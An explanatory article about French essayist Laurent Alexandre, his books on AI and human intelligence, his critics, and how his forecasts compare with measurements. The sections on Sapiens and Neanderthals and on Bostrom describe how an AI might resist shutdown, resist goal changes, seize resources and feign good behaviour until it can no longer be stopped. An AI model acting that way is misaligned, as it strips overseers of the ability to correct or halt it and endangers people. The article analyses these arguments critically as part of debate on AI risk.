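# Laurent Alexandre's warnings about superhuman AI and the French scientists who rejected them

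## Who Laurent Alexandre is and what he brought into the French debate

Laurent Alexandre is a French surgeon, internet entrepreneur and essayist. Since the 2010s he has argued loudly, in books, magazine columns and lectures, that artificial intelligence will overtake human intelligence and that people will have to raise their own mental abilities to keep up. Many French scientists reject this argument, some because they think he misunderstands the machines, others genetics, and a few have written replies that name him. By late 2026 Alexandre was speaking before parliament, where he attacked experts who offered reassurance about AI, and campaigning to make AI an issue in the 2027 presidential election.

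### Surgeon, founder, lecturer

Alexandre trained as a urological surgeon but did not operate for long. According to *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, a profile in Le Quotidien du Médecin from about 2018, when he was 58, he followed his medical diploma with studies at Sciences Po, the political-science school in Paris, an MBA at the business school HEC, and finally the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which trained France's senior civil servants. He then went into business instead of the civil service. Some short biographies, such as Aspen France's, also call him a neurobiologist, and none of them lists a degree in computer science.

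The company behind Doctissimo, the health website that made Alexandre rich, is older than the website, and biographies tend to confuse the two. Vercher and Touboul (2008) trace the company's history in *Diffusion de l'information et médiation dans le domaine de la santé*. Alexandre founded it as Medcost in December 1994, and in 1995 it opened what they describe as the first French website devoted to medicine. Medcost built internet services for other businesses and managed online clinical trials and electronic patient records. In 2000 it floated on the stock exchange and launched doctissimo.fr for the general public, and in July 2007 the whole company took the site's name. *Laurent Alexandre*, his author page on the French news site Atlantico, dates the founding of Doctissimo to the 1990s, which is true only of the company. Aspen France calls him a co-founder, and a web notice, *Le recul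 de la mort*, names the other as Claude Malhuret, a doctor and politician, though the notice is thin evidence.

The media group Lagardère bought control of Doctissimo in February 2008. According to Lagardère's *Agreement to acquire Doctissimo, France’s leading provider of websites for women* (2008), it bought 53.38% of the capital from "its founders" at a price that valued the whole company at €138 million. According to the profile in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Alexandre received half of the sale price. The founders' stake came to about €74 million, so the profile can only be right if nearly all of it was his.

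He bought DNAVision, a Belgian DNA sequencing company, in 2010 and a stake in the business newspaper *La Tribune* in 2013, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014). He was running DNAVision while telling the public that cheap genome sequencing would transform medicine. This gave him a commercial interest in people believing the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast false.

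He became more widely known through the press and his public lectures. He had a column in the weekly *L'Express*, and the geneticist Axel Kahn complained in the same profile of nearly an article a week in praise of transhumanism. By the time of that profile, a recorded lecture in which he claimed that some people would live a thousand years had passed a million views. He often lectures to the professions whose decline he predicts. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La révolution du big data menace la profession* reports a talk that he opened by calling the health professions suicidal for ignoring technology. He said doctors and pharmacists would be "the nurses of 2030" unless they woke up. By November 2025, he was advising students not to enter medical school at all, in an interview with a magazine for young doctors, What's Up Doc's *Dr Laurent Alexandre : « Les études de médecine ne servent à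 rien »* (2025).

Nicolas Neysen, who teaches digital strategy at the University of Liège's business school, described one of these performances in *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste* (2023). He heard Alexandre speak at a company congress in Wavre, Belgium, in November 2023. He admired the delivery, which reminded him of stand-up comedy, but was appalled by much of the content. Alexandre claimed, for example, that AI is more empathetic than human beings. Behind the claim was a study by researchers in California, in which a chatbot's answers to patients' questions were rated better and more empathetic than doctors' answers. But the chatbot wrote 168 to 245 words while the doctors wrote 17 to 62, and nobody in the experiment met a patient face to face. The researchers had acknowledged both limitations, which Alexandre did not mention, according to Neysen.

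### The books

These are his main books since 2011:

- 2011: *La Mort de la mort*, on how medical technology might push back death.
- 2014: *La Défaite du cancer*, on the coming defeat of cancer.
- 2016: *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, twelve debates on transhumanism, with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier.
- 2017: *La guerre des intelligences*, on human intelligence in competition with AI.
- 2019: *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?*, on AI and politics, with the politician Jean-François Copé.
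- 2023: *La guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT*, the 2017 argument reworked after the arrival of chatbots.
- 2025: *Ne faites plus d'études*, against long university courses, with the essayist Olivier Babeau.
- 2026: *Vivre 1.000 ans*, on very long lives in a world run by AI, with the entrepreneur Alexandre Tsicopoulos.

Alexandre's early books are about medicine. AI becomes the main subject in 2017, and his latest book combines the two. According to Lui Magazine's *L’amour survivra-t-il à des vies de 1.000 ans ?* (2026), its premise is that marriage, parenthood and the family all become unstable if AI advances faster than expected and medicine radically delays ageing.

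### Five terms, and a game of Go

Much of the French argument depends on terms that sound alike. *Superhuman AI*, which French writers also call *superintelligence*, means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This definition concerns only performance. In French usage, *strong AI* (*IA forte*) means a machine with consciousness, feelings or a will of its own, as opposed to one that only performs tasks well.

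The game of Go shows why superhuman AI and conscious AI need separate names. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated who was likely to win from a given position, looked ahead along the moves that seemed promising, and played the one with the best prospects. That procedure doesn't require a program to know it is playing, enjoy winning or mind losing. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and, as far as anyone can tell, experienced nothing. It was also useless at everything else, so it was nowhere near superhuman AI in the full sense. A system with the same kind of advantage at law, chemistry, programming and nearly all other mental work would be superhuman AI, whether or not it was conscious.

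"Machines feel nothing" is therefore a good answer to someone who predicts strong AI, but not to someone who predicts superhuman AI. Alexandre has given his critics some excuse for replying to the strong AI prediction. Luc Picard (2018), in his review *La Guerre des Intelligences*, notes that Alexandre's 2017 book imagines a self-aware AI with free will. Agence Europe's review of the 2023 edition, *La guerre des intelligences*, shows that the book's scenarios still include a self-aware strong AI that decides whether to enslave humans or destroy them. Alexandre's claim that machines will outperform people doesn't depend on any of this, but a reader who met both ideas in the same book could easily suppose that it did.

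The *singularity* is a predicted moment when machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer follow or control the change. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term and predicted the singularity for 2045. French audiences often got a simpler version. The notes of a 2016–2017 lecture course at a Protestant parish in Paris, which EPUDF Auteuil (2023) put online, leave out self-improvement and define the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, thanks to the exponential growth in computing power known as Moore's law. The lecturer also doubted this mechanism, because chips already had problems with heat and parts of them would soon be only a few dozen atoms across.

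*Transhumanism* is the view that technology should be used to raise human abilities and lifespan beyond their natural limits. Transhumanists usually call the means *human enhancement*, which is raising the abilities of healthy people by genetic, medical or electronic methods. Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) separates an intellectual side, the claim that such a transformation is possible and highly desirable, from a practical side, developing the technologies and steering public policy and research money towards them. This distinction helps place Alexandre, because a person can believe that the transformation is coming without wanting it.

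*AI existential risk* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It does not require a conscious machine, only a very capable one that people fail to control. The subject had reached the general press in France by September 2026, when Atlantico asked a panel of commentators, including Alexandre, what to make of a 10% chance of extinction (*10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète*, 2026).

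### How the ideas reached French readers

These ideas reached France in the mid-2010s, mostly from abroad. Kurzweil's 2005 book on the singularity had a French edition, *Humanité 2.0*. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out at length how a machine cleverer than people might escape their control. That autumn Elon Musk called AI perhaps the biggest existential threat humanity faced, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The French press carried both warnings. AlphaGo's victory followed in March 2016. That same year the philosopher and former education minister Luc Ferry published *La révolution transhumaniste*. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* recalls with some irritation that *L'Express* greeted the book with a headline saying that living 300 years would one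 day be possible.

Many French readers encountered warnings about AI alongside promises of near-immortality and brain implants, and Alexandre's own writing mixed the two. The prologue to *Les robots font-ils l’amour ?* (Alexandre and Besnier, 2016) begins with the defeats of Garry Kasparov at chess and Lee Sedol at Go and concludes that the fields in which humans still beat machines are shrinking. A page later it moves on to artificial hearts, gene repair and the "euthanasia of death". In the opening chapter, Alexandre cites Bostrom for an estimate of how far embryo selection could raise a country's IQ, but doesn't mention Bostrom's warning about uncontrollable machines there. A French biologist who opened the book in 2016 could understandably have dismissed AI risk along with the idea of living for a thousand years.

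### Is he a transhumanist?

Others have called him a transhumanist for more than a decade. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien described him as "close to" transhumanism in 2014. Kahn called him its ardent champion, the opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal called him a zealous apostle, and Neysen called him the movement's representative in France in 2023. That last description is odd, because France has a transhumanist association with its own activists. European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre*, from around 2019, describes him only as "interested in" the movement.

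His own statements are harder to pin down. In *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, an interview from some time after 2013, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that he was keeping his distance from transhumanist ideas. He called the technology companies moving into medicine barbarians, and said that living to 200 would soon be commonplace and that some people might reach a thousand. At that point he could fairly claim to be predicting much longer lives rather than advocating them.

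The 2016 book makes that claim harder to sustain. Its prologue treats transhumanists as other people, influential in Silicon Valley, who believe that enhancement is humanity's only chance of not being overtaken by its own machines. In the book's debate, though, Alexandre clearly argues for enhancement. He says that medicine will move from repair to enhancement within decades and that a vaccinated person is already enhanced. He complains that the French are "ultra-bioconservative". Yet he also calls the return of eugenics a political bomb that went unnoticed, and says it grieves him. Two years later he debated the biologist Jacques Testart, a pioneer of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in France, who described eugenics as another word for transhumanism. According to *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), a report on the bioethics news site Gènéthique, Alexandre did not deny the connection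 and answered that IVF could serve either medicine or enhancement.

By 2023 he was arguing in his own name for what the 2016 prologue had attributed to the transhumanists. Agence Europe's reviewer found him generally favourable to the movement, though critical of its extremes, and reported his view that people would need brain implants or genetic selection to keep up with AI. The label therefore seems mostly fair, since he shares the transhumanists' forecast and a large part of their remedy. But he doesn't consistently share their enthusiasm. *Vivre 1.000 ans* came out in 2026 as a warning. In Atlantico's *Laurent Alexandre : "Vivre 1000 ans, la Silicon Valley y croit* (2026), he attributes to Silicon Valley the belief in a thousand-year life, which he used to predict himself, and says humanity is clearly not ready for it.

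## The argument of La guerre des intelligences, step by step

Alexandre made his fullest case about AI in *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), after presenting parts of it to audiences. In January 2017 he spoke for twenty minutes at an information day on AI in the French Senate. The video, a single fixed shot, reached a million views on Facebook in a week, according to L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). He argued that AI costs nothing and threatens hundreds of thousands of jobs, so children must learn to complement it. He was to explain how in his next book.

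Despite its title, the book is largely about schools. The subtitle translates as "how artificial intelligence will revolutionise education". The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine intelligence is becoming nearly free, while human intelligence remains slow and expensive to produce.
2. Intelligence largely decides a person's income, health and power. Alexandre calls it "the mother of all inequalities".
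3. People inherit much of their intelligence, so schools can do little to even it out.
4. From the 2030s, the IQ a person needs to stay competitive with AI will rise considerably.
5. Society must therefore raise biological intelligence and share it out more equally, in the end by acting on brains directly.

In this argument, people lose work, income and influence, but humanity survives. Alexandre also suggests that machines might one day eliminate us. That claim rests on quite different assumptions, so a critic could refute either argument without refuting the other.

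### From free machines to better brains

According to the publisher's summary of the 2017 edition, it takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist and a few hours to educate an AI. Copying widens the gap, because each radiologist must be trained individually, but a company that trains one program to read scans can run as many copies as its computers will hold.

In 2017, Alexandre considered AI "still utterly unintelligent" and didn't expect it to approach the versatility of the human brain before 2030, according to a French review of the book that the translation site Worldcrunch published in English. In extracts printed by Le Quotidien du Médecin, he writes that the AI of the day would soon compete with radiologists but could not match a general practitioner, because it lacked memory and couldn't work across fields. His argument about displacement therefore depends only on narrow,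 unconscious programs that do particular jobs well and cheaply.

Alexandre also did not predict the end of work. When Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, asked him about jobs, he answered that the fear of mass replacement was not rational in the short term. He said that robots able to replace a cleaner were still years away, and that people would invent new occupations, as they had invented web design and app development. He worried instead about who would be able to do the new jobs. With AI cheap and human intelligence expensive, he expected the least gifted and least innovative people to be left behind.

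This step is less obvious than Alexandre makes it sound. When something becomes abundant, its price usually falls, so free machine intelligence might make clever people less valuable. To conclude the opposite, he must also assume that AI replaces less able people and makes abler people more productive. His own medical example fits this assumption badly. Radiologists are no less intelligent than general practitioners, yet he expects AI to overtake them first because their work is narrower. How exposed people are to AI depends on their tasks as well as their ability.

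The claim that intelligence decides income, health and power relies heavily on IQ, a test score that ranks a person within a population. The average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. Picard, a retired professor of neuroradiology, notes that Alexandre admits IQ is a mediocre measure but still bases much of his case on it. For example, Alexandre cites a gap of 14 years in life expectancy between people with low and very high IQs. But people with high scores also tend to have more education, more money and safer jobs, so the gap doesn't show how many years a higher IQ alone would add.

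Alexandre told Bloëdt, in *The management of intellectual inequalities is the greatest challenge*, that a skilled AI engineer could earn several million dollars a month. Very few people, if any, earn that much, and their pay is poor evidence about the link between IQ and wages for everyone else. His point about power is better. If doctors mostly carry out what software recommends, he argues, medical and ethical authority passes to the people who design the software. That could happen whatever the doctors' IQs are. Alexandre expects most of the designers to be in America or China.

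He then argues that school can't close the gap, since DNA determines at least half of our intelligence and "everything happens before birth". But his own figure leaves room for other influences, and some of the facts Picard picks out of the book also weaken his argument. Alexandre reports that the average French IQ fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by eight points, and that building latrines raises a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because it prevents infections that harm children's brains. If those figures are right, the environment matters a great deal, and it can change a population's scores far faster than its genes change.

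The conclusion contains two separate demands, to raise everyone's intelligence and to equalise it. If everyone gained 20 IQ points, people would be better placed against the machines, but the gaps between people would be just as wide. (Alexandre's rising threshold only makes sense on a fixed scale, such as today's, because a newly standardised test would reset the average to 100.) Alexandre wants both because he doesn't think democracy can survive the present gaps in intellectual ability once AI is almost free. He told Miailhe that education and training should come first but would not be enough.

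In an opinion piece on the book, also translated by Worldcrunch, Alexandre rejects a universal income and calls for "universal brain development" instead. As he sees it, taxes and benefits compensate people for having lost, whereas brain enhancement would let them compete. But a society wouldn't have to choose between the two. Someone who accepted his whole argument about inequality could still prefer redistribution, particularly during the decades before enhancement worked, if it ever did.

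### The QCIA

Alexandre has a partial answer to the problem with IQ. He would like society to move towards the QCIA, a "quotient of complementarity with AI", which would measure how well a person works alongside AI. For example, of two accountants with the same IQ, one might spend the day on calculations that software does better, while the other leaves the calculations to the software, notices when a result makes no sense and explains it to the client. The second should score much higher on a QCIA test.

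This explains the radiologist's vulnerability to automation much better than IQ does. A radiologist may be brilliant and still do work that a machine can take over entirely, while a family doctor draws on a patient's history, circumstances and several branches of medicine at once.

The QCIA would be awkward as a number, though. IQ compares people with other people, but complementarity depends on what machines can do, which keeps changing. The second accountant's score could collapse simply because a new program can detect nonsensical results. Schools would struggle to prepare six-year-olds for a test whose contents depend on the software available twenty years later.

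The QCIA also gives a reason to question Alexandre's remedy. If people can learn to complement AI, training could provide some of the protection he wants without intervening in anyone's brain or embryos. He seems to think that this ability itself depends on high intelligence. In Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, he predicts that highly intelligent people will manage to work with AI while those who are "a little less bright" will be marginalised in the labour market. That may be true, but his case for the remedy depends on showing it.

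### Two humanities and three scenarios

Natural differences in ability could cause the division he describes to Technologist, even without enhancement. In the book he also describes a division that enhancement would cause. Some people would refuse to have their brains or their children's genes altered. Alexandre calls them the "Amish of intelligence" and expects them to remain a minority. The gap between them and everyone else would grow until there were two humanities, one with extremely high IQs and the other intellectually disabled by comparison, though its members might be no less able than people are today. He imagines a new welfare benefit for the second group, a "social minimum" for cognitive inferiority.

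So enhancement could produce the inequality it is supposed to cure, unless nearly everybody received it at about the same time. Alexandre seems aware of this. One heading in the 2023 version predicts that the march towards equal intelligence will begin with an explosion of inequality, according to the contents pages of the Brazilian edition, *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024).

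Both editions have a chapter on three scenarios for the future. Agence Europe describes them as they appear in the 2023 edition:

- **A great conservative leap backwards.** Robots and AI upset the labour market, and voters turn to parties that promise to put everything back as it was. Opponents of brain implants and embryo selection gain support.
- **A race for intelligence.** Countries and rival groups enhance their populations to dominate one another, much as they once built up arms. Religious and ethnic rivalries continue, now between people with stronger brains.
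- **A neuro-dictatorship.** Technology companies, autocrats or a single party gain control over people's minds. Eventually a self-aware AI might hold that power instead.

The scenarios can overlap, as the reviewer points out. A country could elect conservatives, watch a rival enhance its children, and join the race in a panic. Alexandre doesn't present any of the three as the good outcome. In the third, he worries more about freedom of thought than about jobs. According to Picard, Alexandre warns that technology will make it possible to manipulate our memories and convictions, and he treats protecting the brain as a central ethical question.

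The same quarrel over enhancement leads Alexandre to predict that the most relevant political divide will shift from left against right to transhumanists against bioconservatives, who want to keep human biology roughly as it is. The prediction follows from his view of inequality. Left and right argue about how much income the state should redistribute, but if the state could equalise brains, people would argue more about whether it should do that.

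He was already sorting his opponents this way when the book came out. Édouard Tétreau in *Le Figaro* and Laetitia Strauch-Bonart in *Le Point* had objected that intelligence isn't everything and that our humanity doesn't come down to cognitive ability. In his opinion piece, Alexandre called them "neuro-conservatives" and accused intellectual elites of wanting to keep their monopoly on intelligence. He was responding to their supposed motives rather than their objection, since someone with no privilege to protect can still think that a person's worth doesn't depend on IQ. The new divide he predicted had evidently not replaced the old one by 2026, when he was still campaigning to get AI onto the agenda of a presidential election.

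### Sapiens and Neanderthals

Alexandre makes the extinction claim when he imagines an AI that is aware of itself and has free will. He refers to Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, a popular history of humankind, and reminds readers that our ancestors eliminated the Neanderthals, who were also culturally advanced. He suggests that a more capable AI might eliminate us, as our ancestors did the less capable Neanderthals.

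The extinction warning does not depend on cheap AI, inherited IQ or unequal schools, since a hostile machine would threaten the gifted and the less gifted alike. Alexandre also puts displacement and extinction on different timetables. He expected economic pressure within years but told Technologist that strong AI was some decades away. He told Miailhe that hostile AI could emerge in "20 years, 200 years or 2,000 years", a range so wide that the prediction is hard to disprove.

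"Eliminated" overstates the historical evidence. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals vanished, and their explanations include climate, small scattered populations, competition for food and interbreeding, which left many people alive today with a little Neanderthal DNA. The comparison also leaves out the drives that evolution gave Sapiens, such as hunger and the urge to protect offspring. A machine has no such ancestry, so Alexandre has to explain why it would want anything that conflicts with our survival. Free will doesn't explain it, because a free being could also decide to leave us alone.

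In the interview with Miailhe, Alexandre sketches another way his economic argument could lead to the loss of human control. He starts from the economist David Ricardo's 1817 example of trade in wine and cloth between Portugal and England, which showed that two countries gain when each concentrates on what it does comparatively best. Some people apply this to AI and suggest leaving data to the machines and keeping empathy for ourselves. In a children's cancer ward, for example, AI would analyse the genetic data and nurses would comfort the patients. Alexandre accepts that this makes economic sense, but he objects that a humanity specialised in kindness would have given up every position of power, and that AI systems are unlikely to stay aligned with us for ever.

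This argument is better than the one about Neanderthals. It requires only that people gradually hand over important work to a machine whose aims later diverge from ours, and the machine need not be conscious. Each step could make sense for the hospital or company that takes it. Alexandre's answer, that humans must keep competing in technology by joining their brains to it, is the weak part, because it helps only if improved brains can keep up with improving machines.

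### What Bostrom argues without consciousness

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Alexandre had cited in 2016, explains why a superintelligent machine might harm us, an explanation missing from the Neanderthal comparison. Bostrom also compares species. He observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours could come to depend in the same way on such a machine. His explanation of why it might harm us does not involve consciousness.

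He begins with goals. In his sense, a system has a goal if its choices reliably steer towards some result, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Becoming cleverer would not by itself make a machine kind, or even interested in human welfare.

Next he argues that very different goals call for similar means. A machine meant to make paperclips and one meant to prove theorems would both get more done if they kept running, if nobody changed their goals, and if they controlled more energy and raw materials. Either machine would therefore have reason to resist being switched off and to take resources that people need, without hating them or fearing death. If it were also much more capable than we are, it might behave well until we could no longer stop it,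 and then pursue its goal in ways that killed people as a side effect.

This matters in France because a common reply there is that machines have no consciousness. In *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?*, published by the French free-software association April, a speaker says that nobody knows how to give a machine *conatus*, Spinoza's word for each thing's striving to go on existing. The speaker adds that machines have no consciousness, emotions or aims of their own, but agrees that they can beat us at very specific tasks. That answers Alexandre's warning about self-aware AI but not Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require anyone to build in a wish to survive. A machine that can plan would have reason to stay switched on, because doing so would help it achieve almost any ambitious goal it had been given.

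Alexandre's version is quick to grasp, and it points to a real case in which one kind of human disappeared after another arrived. It also keeps attention on power, whereas Bostrom's paperclip example can sound like a joke. But Alexandre's version has serious drawbacks. It seems refuted as soon as someone shows that machines are not conscious, and it encourages people to wait for signs of consciousness before they worry. It also gives engineers very little to do, because nobody can fix in advance a problem that comes from a machine's free will, while researchers could prevent one that comes from badly chosen goals by working on how to choose and check them.

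Bostrom's argument also has gaps. He assumes a system that pursues one goal consistently and on a large scale, and no such system existed when he wrote in 2014. A critic could reasonably have doubted that anyone would build one, but that doubt is about how future machines will behave, which their lack of feelings doesn't settle.

### What changed in 2023

*La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* has 473 pages, up from 339 in the original. The French defence ministry's library catalogues the 2017 book under education and the 2023 hardback under artificial intelligence, and the summaries show the same change. The 2017 summary is about how children can stay competitive. The summary of the 2024 paperback is about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wants to create a superintelligence that will compete with our brains, and the dangerous worldwide race that results.

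The five steps had barely changed by 2023. In an article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire that year, Alexandre repeats that AI production will be unlimited and nearly free, that DNA determines more than half of our intelligence, and that brain enhancement will replace taxation as the means of reducing inequality. The main difference is that readers, who in 2017 had to imagine a machine competing with a professional, could now ask ChatGPT to draft a letter or explain a diagnosis. He warned, though, that it invented answers with "disconcerting aplomb" when it lacked information on a subject.

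He also argues that the privileged will eventually pay to enhance other people's brains out of self-interest. He says the nineteenth-century bourgeoisie imposed vaccination and hygiene because the microbes of the poor threatened them too, and he expects the elites of 2050 to support enhancement because they will fear that less gifted people might destroy the social order. This seems to conflict with his earlier charge that elites cling to their monopoly on intelligence, unless fear eventually overcomes their selfishness.

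His timetable creates a harder problem. He expects a social crisis as soon as the next version of ChatGPT spreads, but he doesn't expect education to become a "branch of medicine" until 2040. By his own dates, most of the people hit by the crisis would be adults long before the remedy was ready.

The article also predicts an ethical crisis, when enhancement becomes necessary, and finally an "existential" one. Alexandre uses the word to mean a crisis of identity, in which AI will challenge what we are as individuals and human beings, rather than AI existential risk.

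The new edition has a chapter whose heading warns that humanity's life is at risk, and it includes a section on GPT-4 and poisons. The next chapter is about whether the world will unite in the face of AI, and one of its headings refers to the "Nash equilibrium" of a race to the abyss. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone. If each laboratory expects the others to carry on, it would only fall behind by stopping, so all of them may continue even if every one would prefer a general halt. Such a race doesn't require a conscious machine, and another heading describes ChatGPT as revolutionary but unconscious.

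Much of the added length covers other subjects, including whole chapters attacking environmentalists under headings such as "Low-tech is death". Agence Europe's reviewer thought the book well worth reading, but complained of obsession and repetition and said that Alexandre often built his case on insufficient data. The reviewer's examples were the passages on climate change and a claim about the safety of the modern world that relies on estimates of deaths from witch hunts and Aztec sacrifice. These criticisms don't refute the argument about cheap intelligence, but they give readers who know those subjects a reason to check Alexandre's other figures.

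### The doubts he voices himself

Alexandre is less certain than his lectures suggest. In the 2017 book he wonders how far a human being can be reduced to a program, whether DNA or software. The question matters to his argument because he relies on something close to that reduction when he treats intelligence as a quantity that genes largely fix and engineers can raise.

He also acknowledged that specialists disagreed, telling Miailhe that experts had never agreed so little in the history of technology. He then named Elon Musk and Jack Ma, who were worried, and Tim Cook, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of IBM, who were not. All of them ran companies and none was an AI researcher, so the list shows little more than disagreement among business leaders.

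His doubts about the remedy are more personal. He told Technologist that neither embryo selection nor brain implants appealed to him, though he believed both would come, and that he would choose embryo selection if he had to. The book ends with a letter urging his children not to let "deadly utopias" deceive them, however attractive they look, and to fight their genetic and neurobiological determinisms. That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that everything happens before birth.

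## His forecasts and how they compare with measurements

Alexandre attaches figures and dates to his predictions, which makes them easier to check than those of most essayists. But he gives many of the figures in talks, and the printed versions often come from other people's accounts.

In 2017, Alexandre told the summer conference of MEDEF, the main French employers' federation, that AI's productivity was multiplying by 100 every year. Olivier Ezratty, a French technology consultant, reported the claim that September in Opinions Libres' *Douze mythes de l'intelligence artificielle*. According to the notes for a podcast episode, *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Alexandre said at a dinner debate on 28 January 2025, organised by the think tank Cercle Humania, that AI was gaining one IQ point every 4.5 days and that human intelligence would be a thousandth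 of AI's within a decade. The notes paraphrase him, so his exact words may have been more careful.

His predictions of when AI will overtake people are better documented. In an interview for Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, he said it would happen in "a thousand to two thousand days at most". The interview is undated, but he speaks of 2023 as past, so the thousand days would end no earlier than late September 2026 and the two thousand no earlier than June 2029.

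In November 2026, while promoting a book on the presidential election, he said in the podcast episode *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* that AI "should" overtake nearly all humans in 2027. In the quotation used to advertise the episode, "should" became "will" and "nearly all" became "all". The journalist Colombain (2026) also printed the stronger version in *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*.

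He has also made medical forecasts. *GPT טוב פי 4 באבחון מכל רופא בעולם*, an article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, reported on his appearance on the French show *Légende* in 2026. He predicted that within a decade the law would forbid doctors to diagnose or prescribe without an AI's approval, and that AI would eliminate every known human disease by 2040.

| Forecast | When he made it, and the source | Due | Status in November 2026 |
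|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not approach the versatility of the human brain before 2030 | 2017 book, as a reviewer reported it | 2030 | Probably too cautious |
| AI's productivity multiplies by 100 every year | 2017 talk, reported by Opinions Libres | Every year | No unit given, and far too fast on any plausible one |
| AI overtakes the human brain in 1,000 to 2,000 days | 2024 or later, his own words in Revue Politique et Parlementaire | Late 2026 to mid-2029, or later | Open |
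| AI gains one IQ point every 4.5 days | January 2025 talk, paraphrased in podcast notes | Immediately | About five times too fast on one public test |
| Human intelligence is a thousandth of AI's | Same talk | January 2035 | Open, but nobody could measure it |
| Doctors may not diagnose or prescribe without AI | 2026 broadcast, reported by Kikar HaShabbat | About 2036 | Open |
| AI eliminates all known diseases | Same broadcast | 2040 | Open |
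| AI overtakes nearly all humans | November 2026, his own words | End of 2027 | Open, and vague about the tasks |

### A hundredfold every year

Anything that multiplies by 100 every year grows by a factor of ten billion in five years. If productivity means the number of medical scans a program can read for one euro, a program that could read one scan per euro in 2017 would have been able to read ten billion in 2022, more than one for every person alive. By 2026 it would have been able to read a billion billion.

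Ezratty asked which unit Alexandre had in mind, since productivity could mean speed, cost per task or the quality of the results, and these don't rise together. He then compared the chips Nvidia released in 2017, of a kind commonly used for AI, with its 2016 generation. Raw performance on the calculations used in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rose by a factor of 1.8 to 9.3. The gain was smaller in practice, with a standard image-recognition network training 2.4 times faster on the new chips and, once trained, running 3.7 times faster.

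He found that a laboratory could train a network about 100 times faster by using 40 of the new chips together instead of a single old one. But it would have to pay for 40 chips, each only 2.4 times as productive as the old one.

This rebuts the number well, but it leaves out improvements in software. A method that needs a tenth of the calculations makes the same chip ten times as productive. Ezratty knew that software improves, since the first of his twelve myths is that AI algorithms had not changed in twenty years. Even so, with chips contributing a factor of 2.4, better methods would have had to contribute a factor of more than 40 in a single year for Alexandre to be right.

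Ezratty also disputed two premises of Alexandre's book, that AI learns almost instantly and that it costs almost nothing. He wrote that training one system to do one job took hours at best and sometimes weeks, and that specialists had to repeat the training many times to find a design that worked. One Nvidia server cost $129,000. But he agreed that a trained network was cheap to copy and run, and that an AI ten times cheaper than a person would already be a revolution. That is nearly enough to support Alexandre's economic argument, so Alexandre gained nothing by claiming a hundredfold improvement every year.

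### What Ezratty got wrong

Some of Ezratty's own judgements have not held up well. He described OpenAI as a research organisation that Elon Musk had created, with a billion dollars, to monitor and analyse the development of AI. He compared it to an employers' federation that sets out to make capitalism responsible. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering) that advanced the state of the art between September 2024 and June 2026, ten of them built by OpenAI.

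He also rejected as dogma the idea that narrow AI leads naturally to general AI. He argued, correctly, that people who extrapolated from Moore's law were wrong to treat intelligence as a single quantity, raw computing power. But he also relied on the complexity of the brain, pointing out that scientists couldn't describe precisely how memory works. They still can't, but engineers built general-purpose systems without that knowledge. They trained networks on the narrow task of predicting the next word in a text, and the same networks turned out to be able to translate, write programs and answer exam questions.

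Ezratty had been more careful about deep learning itself. He said it could solve only certain classes of problem, "at least" with the methods of the time. That qualification keeps his statement from being wrong, but a company that read the article in 2017 would hardly have prepared for what deep learning could do by 2026.

Alexandre called AI a "free rider" on human knowledge and gave the example of AlphaGo, which had drawn on 150,000 games by the best human players. The example went out of date within a month, when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The new program learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the earlier version. His description still suits chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

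Ezratty was right about IBM's Watson, which IBM had promoted as a revolution in cancer care. He warned that it relied on published research that other scientists often couldn't reproduce, and he saw no sign yet that it was replacing cancer specialists. IBM later sold much of its Watson Health business. Ezratty was good at checking claims about existing products, but that didn't enable him to predict how far the technology would go.

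### One IQ point every 4.5 days

Alexandre's rate of one IQ point every 4.5 days comes to about 81 points a year. When OpenAI's o1 model came out in 2024, testers put the best AI between 100 and 120, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. At his rate, a machine that started at 120 when he spoke in January 2025 would have passed 200 within a year. An IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, and the highest scorer among eight billion people would be at about 195. A machine's IQ above 200 would therefore be meaningless, because there would be no people to rank it against.

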